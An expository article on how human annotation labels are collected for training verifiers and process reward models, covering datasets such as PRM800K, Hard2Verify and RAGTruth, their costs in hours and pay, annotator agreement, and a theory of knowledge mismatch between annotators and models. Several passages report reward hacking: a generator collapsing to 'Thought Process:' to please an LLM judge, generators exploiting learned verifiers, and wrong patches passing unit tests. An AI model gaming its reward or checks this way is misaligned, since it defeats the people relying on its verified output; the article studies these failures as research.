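# Human labels for training verifiers of model reasoning: what they cost and how well they fit what models know

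## What verifiers are and where human labels enter

A verifier is a model trained to judge whether the output of another model, the generator, is correct. The generator writes an answer, a proof or a chain of reasoning, and the verifier returns a score, usually an estimate of the probability that the whole text, or one step of it, is right. Verifiers learn from examples already labeled as correct or incorrect, and the most direct way to get these labels is to pay people (annotators) to read the generator's output and mark the mistakes. Programs can supply some labels instead, by comparing a final answer with an answer key or by running code against tests, and developers now rely heavily on these checks in mathematics and programming. Annotators are much harder to replace where a program can't test correctness.

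### Why anyone trains a verifier

In 2021, OpenAI's GPT-3 models still failed at word problems that a bright middle school student can solve. One bad line was enough to ruin a solution because the model couldn't go back and fix it. In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) estimated that a model trained only on worked solutions would need 10^16 parameters, more than fifty thousand times as many as the largest GPT-3, to solve 80 percent of such problems. They called this extrapolation naive.

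"Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" trained a generator briefly on about 7,500 problems with worked solutions, then had it write 100 solutions to each problem. A program marked each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone, and a second model, the verifier, learned to predict those marks. On a new problem, the generator again wrote 100 solutions, and the system returned the one the verifier scored highest. The method relies on judging a solution being easier than producing one. Even a generator that is right only one time in ten becomes useful if a verifier can pick out the correct solution. With a verifier, a 6-billion-parameter model slightly outperformed a 175-billion-parameter model without one, a gain roughly equal to that from making the model thirty times larger.

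Accuracy rose as the generator produced more candidates, up to about 400, but then fell, apparently because a wider search finds wrong solutions that the verifier mistakenly rates highly. A small verifier paired with a large generator also did better than the reverse, which Cobbe and colleagues took as a hint that the verifier often relied on coarse heuristics.

A verifier can be used to choose among samples or to supply the reward in reinforcement learning, where training makes high-scoring outputs more likely. Its errors matter more in reinforcement learning, because the generator drifts towards whatever scores well, whether or not it is right. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty rewards, reports a case in which an LLM judge (a language model that gives the verdict an annotator would otherwise give) gave high scores to stock opening phrases.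 After the generator was trained against this judge, 94 percent of its outputs consisted of the words "Thought Process:".

Finally, a verifier can help people find faults. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) ran their verifier several times over each proof and passed the suspected faults to human reviewers. Checking a suspected fault is easier than finding one from scratch.

### One wrong line

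The difference between kinds of label is easiest to see on a short solution. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) illustrates its labelling with a problem in which the denominator of a fraction is 7 less than 3 times the numerator, and the fraction equals 2/5. The task is to find the numerator, which is 14. Suppose a generator writes the following.

| Line | Generator's text | Step label |
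|---|---|---|
| 1 | Call the numerator x. | correct |
| 2 | The denominator is 3x − 7. | correct |
| 3 | So x/(3x − 7) = 2/5. | correct |
| 4 | So 5x = 2(3x − 7). | correct |
| 5 | So 5x = 6x − 7. | incorrect |
| 6 | So x = 7. | depends on the convention |

On line 5 the generator doubled the 3x but not the 7. The line should read 5x = 6x − 14, which gives x = 14.

An outcome label is one mark for the whole solution. Here it is "incorrect", because 7 is not 14, and a program can assign it without reading lines 1 to 5. A step label marks a single line. Line 6 is hard to label because it follows from line 5 by valid algebra but is still false. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, counted everything from the first major mistake onwards as incorrect, while Lightman and colleagues stopped labelling at the first mistake.

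A verifier that scores each step is a process reward model, or PRM. To rank whole solutions, Lightman and colleagues multiply the probabilities that the PRM gives to the steps, so a solution can never score higher than its lowest-scoring step. Training a verifier on outcome labels is harder because it has to learn which steps are wrong from labels on whole solutions. On hard problems, nearly every solution contains an error, so another "incorrect" label adds little information.

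Outcome labels can also be wrong. If the generator had made a second slip on line 6 and written x = 14, the program would have marked the solution correct. To measure how often right answers follow from flawed reasoning, Uesato and colleagues compared a model trained only on whether its final answers were right with a model trained to imitate human-written solutions. The two got nearly the same share of final answers wrong, 23.5 and 22.3 percent. Among solutions with the right final answer, however, annotators found at least one bad step in 19.8 percent of the first model's and 11.4 percent of the second's. These figures are imprecise. The 19.8 percent becomes 7.9 if both raters had to agree on the error and 31.7 if one was enough. When a verifier chose among the second model's solutions, the second model's rate fell to 3.5 percent with a verifier trained on step labels and 4.4 percent with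 one trained on outcome labels, so either kind removed most of these errors on these easy problems.

Contractors wrote the problems for Cobbe's verifier and re-solved each other's to check the answers. A program could then label 750,000 solutions by their final answers without further human work. The answer key doesn't cover individual steps, however. Uesato and colleagues and Lightman and colleagues both hired annotators to label steps because they knew of no reliable way to automate the task. Lightman and colleagues' project produced PRM800K, a public set of about 800,000 step labels. Researchers have since devised automatic substitutes, chiefly the Monte Carlo label, which scores a step by how often a model that continues from it reaches the known answer.

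### Mistakes of fact

An annotator can reject line 5 using only what is on the page, but some errors can be corrected only with an outside source. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023) quotes a sentence from a biography by the search-assisted system PerplexityAI: "On November 25th, 2023, Glover Teixeira became an American citizen." Wikipedia puts the event in November 2020. A careful reader might have suspected an error, since the system wrote the sentence before that date, but would still have had to look up the correct year because it can't be worked out by reasoning.

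Min and colleagues had annotators split each biography into atomic facts, short statements with one piece of information each, and check every fact against English Wikipedia. A ChatGPT biography contained about 35 facts. A single label for the whole text would have been nearly useless, and even one label per sentence is crude, because two in five ChatGPT sentences mixed supported and unsupported facts.

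The two kinds of check also fail in different ways. Annotators following an argument make mistakes when it is too long or the flaw is too subtle, while those looking up facts make mistakes when the source omits the fact or gives it on another page. Min and colleagues re-examined 30 PerplexityAI facts that annotators had marked as unsupported and found three annotation errors. In one case, Wikipedia mentioned a man's job at a newspaper in the article on the newspaper but not in the article on the man.

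### How far final answers go

For much of mathematics and code, automatic checks of the result have made human labels on solutions unnecessary. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1*, trained a model by reinforcement learning with two rule-based rewards, one for a correct result and one for the required format. A program compared mathematical answers with the key and ran code against test cases. The model's score on AIME 2024, a competition whose answers are numbers, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 percent without any human-labelled chains of reasoning. They kept learned verifiers out of this training because they had seen generators exploit them in long runs.

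Such a system still needs people. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) points out that every new task needs an answer or a test from somewhere. People now label each task once instead of labelling every attempt at it.

The checkers make mistakes too. A program that compares strings may reject "0.5" when the key has "1/2". Gupta and Joshi report that nearly every mathematics answer that rule-based checkers accept is right, but that the checkers recognise only 86 to 93 percent of right answers on average, and 35 to 58 percent on general science questions. Unit tests tend to make the opposite mistake and accept wrong work. An automated attacker found a patch that was known to be wrong but still passed on 28.5 percent of sampled tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software repairs. Better engineering can reduce these errors, but other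 areas have no final answer to check.

A proof can't be graded by matching its final answer, because the theorem already states the conclusion. The argument itself has to be checked. Shao and colleagues observe that models trained on final answers still often wrote invalid proofs and often declared flawed proofs valid. To train a proof verifier, they had mathematical experts score proofs as 0, 0.5 or 1, which took longer as the problems got harder and the errors subtler. If someone writes the theorem and its proof in the language of a proof checker such as Lean, a program can verify every step. This confirms only that the proof establishes the formal statement. Whether that statement captures the intended problem is a separate judgement, and Gupta and Joshi describe an audit of five benchmarks that found some statements that were vacuous and others that nobody could prove.

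Open-ended work is hard to verify because it has many acceptable answers. Creative writing, open questions and long tasks in which a model acts step by step can all have several good outcomes, and how good each one is depends on context and taste. For tasks without a reliable reward signal, Guo and colleagues used human annotation and limited reinforcement learning to a few hundred steps.

A long factual text contains many claims, each of which can be right or wrong. *EAVer* (2026), which presents a trained fact-checking system, notes that in ordinary question answering a search can stop once it finds the answer, whereas a check of a long response has to cover every claim. Splitting the text into claims and searching for evidence on each works as an evaluation. It works less well as a reward because it is slow and because, as *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (2025) points out, a generator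 can raise its score by giving less detail. FActScore has this weakness because it measures the share of stated facts that are supported, so a biography with three supported facts scores higher than one with thirty facts and two errors.

### Whose knowledge goes into a label

Where people still do the labeling, a label depends on what the annotator knows. A knowledge boundary separates what a person or model knows or can work out from everything else. *Knowledge Boundary of Large Language Models* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) defines three nested boundaries for models.

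- The universal boundary encloses everything that people know and can put as a question with an answer.
- The parametric boundary encloses what one model's parameters hold. A fact k counts if at least one way of asking for it succeeds: there is a question and answer (q, a) in Q_k, the set of all phrasings of k, with P(a | q) > ε, where P is the model's probability for the right answer and ε a chosen threshold.
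- The outward boundary encloses what the model shows under test. Here P(a | q) > ε must hold for every phrasing that the tester tried.

The gap between the last two is easy to produce. A model that correctly denies that the earth is flat may agree that it is flat when the prompt opens with misinformation, then deny it again when the prompt also asks for step-by-step thinking. The model's parameters contained the knowledge in all three cases. But if a model's parameters don't contain the winner of the 2024 US presidential election, rephrasing the prompt can't retrieve it.

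This scheme suits facts better than reasoning. Its outer boundary is what people already know, so it has no place for a result that a model works out before any person does. It also groups all people together, though no single annotator knows everything that humanity knows.

The annotator's own boundary is therefore a fourth one. It lies within the universal boundary but crosses the other two, because the annotator knows some things the model doesn't, and the model knows some things the annotator doesn't. A follower of mixed martial arts, Teixeira's sport, may reject the citizenship date from memory. An algebra teacher may not, but will spot the error in line 5 in seconds. Employers can extend this boundary by giving annotators the right material, as Min and colleagues did with Wikipedia and Uesato and colleagues did with a reference solution to each problem, but no reference solution exists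 for a problem that nobody has solved.

Human labels raise two questions. The first is whether labels based on an annotator's knowledge suit a model that knows different things. Annotators mark the mistakes they can recognise, but the verifier has to reproduce those marks using the knowledge in its own parameters, which may be less or more than the annotator's. The second is how much the labels cost as tasks get harder. Yang and colleagues expect direct human evaluation to become more expensive as chains of reasoning lengthen, and expect that near the limits of expertise annotators may need a model's help to find the errors at all.

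## Records of annotation projects: hours, pay and disagreement

The price of human labels depends on a handful of quantities, and most of them multiply. For a project that needs step labels on S solutions, a rough estimate of the total cost C is

C = (S × n × t × r × w) / k + F

- S is the number of solutions that should end up with usable labels.
- n is the average number of steps an annotator judges in each solution.
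- t is the time one judgement takes, in hours.
- r is the number of times somebody reads each step, counting reviews.
- w is the cost of an hour of the annotator's time.
- k is the share of labels that survive quality control.
- F is the cost of screening and training annotators, which changes little with S.

Obtaining usable labels for 1,000 ten-step solutions has a variable cost of $25,000 if each step is read twice at two minutes a reading, annotators earn $30 an hour and 80 percent of the labels are kept. Harder problems tend to raise several of these quantities at once, because the solutions are longer, each step takes more thought, a single reading is no longer reliable and fewer people are qualified to do the work. If the number of steps, the time per reading, the number of readings and the wage all double, the cost rises sixteenfold.

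The easiest way to lower n is to have annotators stop at the first mistake. Suppose each step has a probability p of being wrong when every step before it is right. An annotator who stops at the first error in a solution of m steps then reads (1 − (1 − p)^m)/p steps on average. With ten steps and p = 0.1, that is 6.5 steps, about a third fewer than reading them all. This leaves later steps unlabeled, including any new mistakes unrelated to the first.

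### The PRM800K collection

To build PRM800K, the public dataset described above, Lightman and colleagues collected 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions, nearly eleven per solution. They kept about 800,000 labels for training, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems, and discarded those used only for quality control and those from tasks an annotator had been unable to complete. The share kept, k, is about 0.74, so annotators made about 1.36 judgements for each usable label.

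In the first version of the task, annotators labelled several alternative next steps at each point in a solution, and could write their own if all of them were bad. The solution then continued from a randomly chosen acceptable step. The alternatives were often nearly identical. Some solutions got stuck in long runs of true steps that made hardly any progress, while others needed constant correction. Lightman and colleagues found the procedure cumbersome and replaced it, but kept its roughly 40,000 labels, about 5 percent of the final set.

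In the second version, the generator wrote whole solutions in advance, and the annotator checked each step in order, stopping at the first bad one. In each of ten rounds, the generator wrote many solutions per problem, the current PRM scored them, and annotators mostly received the highest-scoring solutions whose final answers were wrong. Lightman and colleagues then retrained the PRM on all the data collected so far. They reasoned that a wrong solution with a high score must contain at least one step the PRM had scored incorrectly, whereas labeling obvious errors would improve it little.

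As a result, only 13 percent of the solutions in this phase reached the right answer, yet 74 percent of the labelled steps were correct. Annotators spent most of their time confirming good steps. They made about ten judgements per solution on average and could locate at most one mistake in each.

Annotators labelled each step positive, neutral or negative. A neutral step was correct, reasonable and easy to verify, a positive step also moved the solution forward, and all other steps were negative. A correct step could therefore be labelled negative for being unreasonable. Annotators saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, because Lightman and colleagues did not want to bias them towards one approach. Uesato and colleagues had instead supplied a reference solution. A reference solution probably saves time, but annotators may distrust a valid argument that differs from it.

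To enter the second phase, an annotator had to reach 75 percent agreement with the researchers on 30 test questions, for which the researchers had already marked the steps that could reasonably count as wrong. After that, the researchers mixed ten to twenty unannounced test problems into each round of ordinary work. They removed people whose quality had slipped too far and wrote teaching material about common mistakes. These costs belong partly in F and partly in k, since labels on test problems cost money but never reached the training set. The pass mark was fairly forgiving for mathematics with definite answers, since an annotator could disagree with the researchers on one question in four and still start work.

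### Two and a half hours per solution

PRM800K's problems come from MATH, a benchmark of competition problems that mostly have short, checkable answers. Full proofs at Olympiad level take much longer to mark. For *Hard2Verify*, Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) took 80 recent problems from ten competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad, and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions. Removing badly formatted output left 200 solutions with 1,860 steps. A contractor, Turing, supplied 52 annotators, 35 of whom had at least a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field.

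One annotator graded each solution, and three rounds of review followed. Grading a solution took 90 minutes on average and reviewing it took 63, and the longest solution took up to four hours. Across 200 solutions this comes to 510 hours, or about 16 minutes per step. The annotators could use the official solutions, the internet, Python, Mathematica and language models.

The annotators' time went into the checks that the instructions required. If a step cites a theorem, the annotator has to confirm that every assumption holds and that the solution states the theorem's conclusion correctly. If the generator writes that a second case follows by a similar argument, the annotator has to work out whether it does. A step that rests on an earlier mistake counts as wrong even if its own algebra is sound. Annotators labelled every step, so they could not stop at the first error as Lightman and colleagues'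 annotators did.

At this pace, labelling as many solutions as PRM800K contains would take 75,000 × 2.5 = 187,500 hours, or about 94 person-years at 2,000 hours a year. At an assumed $60 an hour, the labels would cost $11.25 million, or about $15 million if a quarter of them again proved unusable. If each PRM800K label took one minute, also an assumption, all 1,085,590 would have taken about 18,000 hours. The two tasks differ in the difficulty of the problems, the standard of proof, the number of readings and the stopping rule, so the tenfold gap only illustrates how quickly the terms in the formula compound. Labelling 75,000 Olympiad proofs this way would be impractical, which helps explain why Pandit and colleagues built a test set and not a training set.

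Proofs in university mathematics took less than a third as long to mark as Hard2Verify solutions. For *QEDBENCH*, Gonzalez, Amiri Bavandpour and colleagues (2026) recruited 48 experts, from people with doctoral coursework to PhD holders, to mark five models' proofs of 272 problems. The subjects ranged from differential equations to graph theory, and experts marked only problems in fields where they had published. They gave each proof a score from 0 to 1, explained the score in writing and marked the errors on a copy of the proof. Two experts marked each problem where possible, and a third settled disagreements. The work took more than 1,000 hours for about 1,360 proofs, or at least 44 minutes per proof, including all readings. It may have been quicker than Hard2Verify because experts did not have to give a verdict on every step and many of the problems came from textbooks and qualifying exams.

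Researchers can also choose tasks that are easy to check. Kamoi, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses*, wanted mistakes that a language model would make often but a person could identify without specialist knowledge. They chose three tasks: writing a mathematics word problem to a list of requirements, checking a claim against supplied evidence, and deciding whether a question contains a factual error that makes it unanswerable. These needed only high-school mathematics and facts from Wikipedia. Fourteen faculty members and graduate students labelled 900 responses for the resulting benchmark, ReaLMistake, in about 90 hours, or about six minutes per response. One person annotated each response and another verified it. The team discarded only 3.8 percent of cases as subjective or otherwise flawed.

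| Project | What annotators judged | Items | Minutes per item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandit and colleagues | Every step of an Olympiad-level solution | 200 | 153 |
| Gonzalez and colleagues | A university-level proof, with errors marked | about 1,360 | at least 44 |
| Kamoi and colleagues | Whether a response contains an error | 900 | 6 |

The highest figure is about twenty-five times the lowest, and all three projects used people with advanced training. The difficulty of the material and the detail of the labels explain far more of this gap than differences in wages plausibly could.

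### Model graders against the experts

Letting a model do the marking could save these hours. Both proof projects collected their labels to test model graders, so both measured how well this works.

Pandit and colleagues tested 29 verifiers, some LLM judges and some PRMs. The table gives results for six of them on the step-by-step task. A verifier that approved everything would score 100 in the first column and 0 in the second.

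| Verifier | Correct steps accepted (%) | Wrong steps caught (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5 | 61.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5 | 22.1 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4 | 10.1 |

Good and bad verifiers differ almost entirely in the second column. Weak verifiers approve almost every step. On one Olympiad problem, Gemini 2.5 Pro showed that two expressions were equal at a single point, then treated them as equal everywhere. Annotators caught the error, but an open verifier from ByteDance accepted the step.

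Finding the first wrong step in a solution was harder. When asked for it directly, GPT-5 named the right step in 63 percent of flawed solutions. The 72-billion-parameter Qwen PRM scored 37.3 on this task in Hard2Verify, compared with 78.3 in ProcessBench, an older benchmark made up mostly of problems with a single final answer. It was a much worse verifier on hard problems than labels on easier ones had suggested.

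Extra computing time helped when gpt-oss-120B used it to reason at length, which raised its combined score from 61 to 75. It added almost nothing when used for a majority vote over many brief verdicts from the smaller gpt-oss-20B, perhaps because each step has to be followed in order and a model that reasons only briefly misses the same things each time. All of these verifiers date from 2025 or earlier, so the individual scores are already out of date.

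Newer judges still had the same weakness in QEDBench, where a proof passes if it scores at least 0.9. The experts passed 67.7 percent of the proofs. GPT-5.2 Pro passed 74.1 percent, including 38 percent of those the experts had failed. DeepSeek-V3 passed 39.6 percent of the proofs the experts had failed and failed 12.3 percent of those they had passed. These errors partly cancelled out, so its overall pass rate of 72.2 percent was closer to the experts' rate. A similar overall pass rate is therefore poor evidence that a judge can replace an annotator. Llama 4 Maverick's overall rate didn't match the experts', and it passed three quarters of the proofs they had failed.

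Gonzalez and colleagues also found subjects where the models graded more harshly than the experts. In complex analysis, several of the models deducted marks when a solution left out standard steps, while the experts accepted the omission. It isn't obvious that the experts are right, since their standard assumes a specialist's common knowledge. A verifier trained on their labels would have to learn what specialists consider too trivial to write down.

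A similar mismatch appears when models check facts. In *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs*, Peisakhovsky, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) asked four models to list every claim in a summary that the source document did not support. The best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, reached an F1 score of 0.67, where F1 combines the share of real errors found with the share of reported errors that are real. Averaged over the models, asking them to reason step by step and then list the errors scored 0.60, while the FActScore approach of splitting a text into atomic facts and checking each one scored 0.55.

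The errors that the models missed most often were true statements that the source article didn't support. If an article mentions a Japanese spacecraft landing on an asteroid and the summary adds that the asteroid was Ryugu, the addition is an error under the annotators' rule, even though it is correct. When people replaced such details with false ones of the same kind, GPT-4o caught 88 percent of them. It could usually find additions, but it tended to accept those that agreed with what it already knew, a mistake that an annotator without that knowledge would not make.

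### Pay and cheaper checks

Checking whether a source document supports a response takes relatively little work, because everything the annotator needs is on the screen. For *RAGTruth*, Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024) collected labels of this kind for nearly 18,000 responses from six models that had answered questions, summarised news or described businesses using supplied text. They paid annotators from a professional vendor $25 an hour. The annotators, who had bachelor's degrees in English, communications or similar fields, marked each unsupported or contradictory passage and assigned it to one of four types.

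Several choices kept annotation time down. The questions were about daily life and came with only three passages each. The business descriptions drew on a short list of fields such as parking and outdoor seating. Each screen showed one source text with all six responses to it, so an annotator could read the source just once.

Two annotators read each of the 17,790 responses, so each minute per reading adds about 590 hours, or nearly $15,000 at that wage. At five minutes per reading, the whole set would cost about $74,000, before any third reviews. Labelling Hard2Verify's 200 solutions would cost about $31,000 at the assumed $60 an hour. The vendor's annotators could label far more texts for the same money, but they couldn't have labelled the Hard2Verify solutions.

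Some projects have no wages to report because the researchers did the work themselves. Peisakhovsky and colleagues made all their own annotations because they judged the task too hard for crowdworkers. This adds nothing to a project's budget, but it takes up researchers' time and doesn't scale to a training set.

Annotators on the cheaper projects need no background in the subject. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them*, Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues (2023) had people look for the first mistake in reasoning by Google's PaLM 2 on four simple tasks: sorting words, tracking shuffled objects, logical deduction and arithmetic. In one example, the model drops "hypochlorite" at the fourth step of alphabetising four words. The researchers chose tasks on which errors would be unambiguous and annotators would need no expertise. On a fifth task, matching brackets, the model's reasoning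 varied so little that a program could do most of the labelling.

At least three people read each of the 1,200 human-labelled solutions. At the average number of steps per solution, that would be about 27,000 judgements, but the actual number was lower because annotators stopped at the first error. Tyen and colleagues called human annotation limited and expensive even on these tasks. Like Lightman and colleagues, they mostly sampled solutions with wrong answers. The finished set, BIG-Bench Mistake, was hard for the models of the time. GPT-4 did best, correctly locating the first mistake in 53 percent of cases.

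### What disagreement adds to the price

A single reading costs the least, but it leaves no way to tell a careful label from a careless one. Most projects therefore pay for at least some second readings, which raises r, and for someone to settle the disagreements.

The simplest measure of reliability is the share of items on which two annotators give the same label. It flatters easy tasks, because two people who guess will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With p_o as the observed agreement and p_e as the agreement expected from chance,

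κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

so 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Krippendorff's alpha follows the same idea and can handle more than two annotators.

In RAGTruth, two annotators agreed on whether a response contained any error for 91.8 percent of responses. If each flagged 43 percent of responses, the rate in the finished labels, they would agree about 51 percent of the time by chance, and kappa would be about 0.83. Agreement on the exact passages was lower, at 78.8 percent. Annotators can agree that a sentence is wrong and still mark different words in it. For example, if a summary contains "a record number of sales" and the source never mentions a record, one annotator may highlight the whole phrase and another only "record". Where the two versions differed considerably, Niu and colleagues paid for a third review.

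A verifier that scores steps needs labels that show where errors occur, so the lower figure is more relevant to training it. Errors are easier to locate in mathematics because solutions are usually already divided into lines.

BIG-Bench Mistake shows that annotators can agree almost completely when the task is simple enough. Krippendorff's alpha ranged from 0.979 to 0.998 on the four human-labelled tasks. The second and third readings were close to unnecessary, because they almost never changed the result. But agreement had to be measured to establish this, and dropping the extra readings would be reckless on harder material.

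Proofs fall between these cases, and the measure has to be looser. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs*, by Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues (2025), five experts scored 435 model-written proofs from 0 to 7. The experts had experience at the level of national Olympiads or the Putnam, an American university competition. A model drafted a marking scheme for each problem, and the experts judged about 85 percent of the schemes to be reasonable and of high quality. Before the main work, they also had a calibration phase to agree on edge cases, which is another cost that belongs in F.

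Forty-one percent of the proofs had more than one scorer, which puts r at 1.41 or slightly higher and makes the marking up to about 30 percent cheaper than if two people had scored every proof. On those proofs, the scores were within one point of each other 87.5 percent of the time, and the experts resolved disagreements by discussion. One point can separate a complete proof from one with a minor gap, so two experts can count as agreeing while disagreeing about whether a proof is fully correct, which is the judgment a yes-or-no verifier has to make.

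Agreement can also be so low that it is hard to say what the label means. *Verifying the Verifiers* (Seo, Han and colleagues, 2025) re-examined 344 suspicious items from existing fact-checking benchmarks. Two of the researchers judged whether a model's reasoning on each item was correct and whether anything in it was debatable. Their first answers agreed for only 52.4 percent of the items. These were the most contentious cases from a much larger pool, so the figure is a poor guide to agreement on ordinary items. They do give a sense of the work needed to clean up the last few percent of a dataset, which here took about four minutes per item plus a further round of review. The rate of revision in that round is uncertain because the appendix reports 65 revised annotations out of 106 cases, while the main text describes 106 cases of one kind and 65 of another.

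Careful annotators can still disagree because they know different things. One item pairs a news story about the football club Manchester United with a statement that calls the team the "Red Devils". A reader who knows the nickname will find the statement supported, while one who doesn't may reasonably say that the story never mentions any Red Devils. Seo and colleagues put a fifth of their ambiguous items in this category, where the verdict depends on outside knowledge that some readers may lack. Adding a third reader won't settle such a case, because the vote will only show how many of the readers have that knowledge.

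### Errors that agreement does not reveal

When two annotators overlook the same mistake, comparing their labels won't reveal it. Finding such mistakes requires rechecking finished labels with a different method, which a few teams have done.

Peisakhovsky and colleagues started from DeFacto, a dataset in which annotators had already explained what was wrong with many summaries. In a sample, only a quarter of the explanations were usable without changes. One summary described a darts player winning "his first BDO world title" against an Australian opponent. The original annotator had noticed that the source did not mention the BDO, a darts organisation, but not that it did not give the opponent's nationality either.

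The team then prompted a model to propose as many further errors as it could, expecting many false alarms, and reviewed the proposals by hand. This raised the number of recorded errors from 1,627 to 2,131, or 31 percent. Of 500 summaries labelled error-free in DeFacto, 128 were found to contain at least one error. A verifier trained on the original labels would have learned to approve all 128, and any verifier that found the mistakes would have been marked wrong on a benchmark built from those labels.

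To check the new labels, the team annotated 150 examples twice and got a raw agreement of 0.88 and a kappa of 0.73. They also dropped 181 examples because they could not decide whether a proposed error was real. The double annotation measures how consistently people judge proposed errors. It does not reveal errors that both the model and the reviewers missed, and Peisakhovsky and colleagues acknowledge that some probably remain.

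Seo and colleagues carried out a broader re-examination, in which four models judged each of 1,749 items from 14 benchmarks. An item went to human reviewers if at least one model contradicted the existing label and a set of LLM judges found nothing wrong with that model's reasoning. This left 344 items for human review. At four minutes per item, reading them once takes about 23 hours, compared with 117 hours for the full set. The reviewers concluded that 117 items had the wrong label and another 159 were ambiguous, together about 16 percent of the full set. In the remaining 68 cases, the model was wrong. RAGTruth, which has two annotators per response, supplied 100 of the items, and seven of those proved ambiguous.

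The 16 percent is best read as a minimum, because nobody rechecked items on which the original annotator and all four models made the same mistake. Even these incomplete corrections changed which verifier seemed best. MiniCheck, a small model trained for fact-checking, dropped from second place to fifth, behind larger models whose scores the faulty labels had lowered.

Suspected errors proposed by a model are cheap to produce, and in both projects they revealed mistakes that ordinary annotation had missed. But an annotator reviewing a list of suspected errors is unlikely to find any that aren't on it, so the labels will probably leave out errors the model missed.

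Kamoi and colleagues tested their annotators more directly by having experts judge 35 responses from each combination of task and generator and comparing the verdicts with the finished labels. The experts' average F1 was 95.7, which the team took as evidence of high agreement, but recall differed between the two generators. In responses from Llama 2 70B, the weaker generator, the experts found 96.7 percent of the errors in the mathematics task and every error in the other two. In GPT-4's responses, they found 81.8 percent in mathematics, 95.5 percent in fact verification and 86.4 percent in the questions that might be unanswerable. They rarely raised false alarms with either generator. Each figure is based on only a couple of dozen errors, but recall was lower for GPT-4 in all three tasks, and the annotators had the same training and needed only high-school mathematics and Wikipedia.

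## Theory: why an annotator's knowledge can be the wrong guide for a model

People who write or mark examples for a model use knowledge that the examples don't contain. Behaviour cloning, the simplest form of imitation learning, trains a model to give the highest possible probability to what people wrote. Because the model is trained only on the text, this causes problems whenever its knowledge differs from the writers'.

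Suppose a model learns from biographies whose writers looked up every birth year. It then has to write about someone who, as far as it can tell, is equally likely to have been born in any of ten years. The writers had no reason to hedge, so the model has no examples of hedging to copy. It picks one of the ten years, states it as confidently as the writers would have, and has a nine in ten chance of being wrong.

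Let h be the fact the writer knew and x the text. A model that imitates the writers as well as it can produces x with probability

P(x) = Σ_h P(x | h) P(h)

where P(h) is how likely each value of h is, given what the model knows. Sampling from P(x) amounts to drawing a value of h at random and then writing what an informed person would write about it. The model's probabilities are accurate, since it gives each year 10 percent and each is right 10 percent of the time. The overconfidence is in the wording. "I don't know" would be a better answer, but informed writers never wrote it.

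The invented year can then lead the model into further errors. In the biographies, a stated birth year was good evidence of the subject's age at later events because the writer had checked it. The model treats its own guess as equally good evidence. *Shaking the foundations* (2021), a paper on sequence models that interact with the world, calls such errors delusions and concludes that "imitation requires knowing the reasons behind actions".

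A model that knows more than the people it imitates has the opposite problem. It asks questions as often as they did, including ones it could answer itself, and then acts as if it knew no more than they did. A difference in skill can have the same effect. A model that is better at mental arithmetic than its demonstrators will still use a calculator as often as they did, even though both had the same numbers in front of them. This is usually less dangerous than bluffing, but it hides what the model can do.

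Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, proved a version of this for agents that imitate a better-informed teacher. The teacher sees the full state S, while the student sees only a part of it, f(S). A student flexible enough to follow any rule based on what it sees ends up with the policy

π_student(o) = E[π_teacher(S) | f(S) = o]

which is the average of what the teacher would do in all the situations that look the same to the student. In one of their examples, an agent faces four doors. One has a code that the agent can learn by trial and error, and opening it always pays 1. Of the other three, one pays 2 and two pay −2, and only the teacher knows which is which. The teacher always goes straight to the best door, so the student opens one of those three at random, earns −2/3 on average and never learns the code.

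Weihs and colleagues also trained students with a limited field of view in a grid world. The students learned the best policies from teachers whose view was closest to their own, so a teacher that sees more can be worse to learn from. *RAIL* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, gives a sufficient condition for the gap to disappear: the teacher's action depends only on what the student sees.

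### From demonstrations to labels

A verifier usually returns a score rather than a biography, so it can learn from an annotator who knows more than it does without learning to bluff. If the annotator knows the birth year, the verifier doesn't, and one claim in ten is right, the verifier's best score for every such claim is 0.1. This score isn't a bluff, but it doesn't separate the right year from the wrong ones, so the annotator's extra knowledge is mostly wasted. If the verifier also learns to write explanations like the annotator's, it may bluff by citing a birth year it doesn't know.

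| | Model knows | Model does not know |
|---|---|---|
| Annotator knows | The label is right and the verifier can learn the reason for it. | The label is right, but the verifier can learn only how often such claims are wrong. If it imitates explanations, it may invent them. |
| Annotator does not know | The label records whether the claim looks right. The verifier learns to disregard what it knows. | The label records whether the claim looks right, and the verifier has no knowledge of its own to set against it. |

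The imitation argument is about demonstrations, and it covers only the two cells in which only one side knows something. Applying it to labels is an extrapolation, and the two cells in which both sides know or neither does are additions to it.

The lower row also assumes that annotators approve what they can't judge. Some may instead reject anything unfamiliar, which would teach the verifier to reject unfamiliar work even when it is correct.

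### Blind spots and random mistakes

Suppose an annotator receives 100 factual claims, 30 of them false. She can judge 60 of the claims and marks the 20 false ones among them. The other 40 look plausible, so she passes them all, including 10 that are false. A verifier that reproduced her labels perfectly would catch only 20 of the 30 errors, yet it would score 100 percent when tested against her labels. If she labelled 10,000 claims of the same kind, she would still miss a third of the errors.

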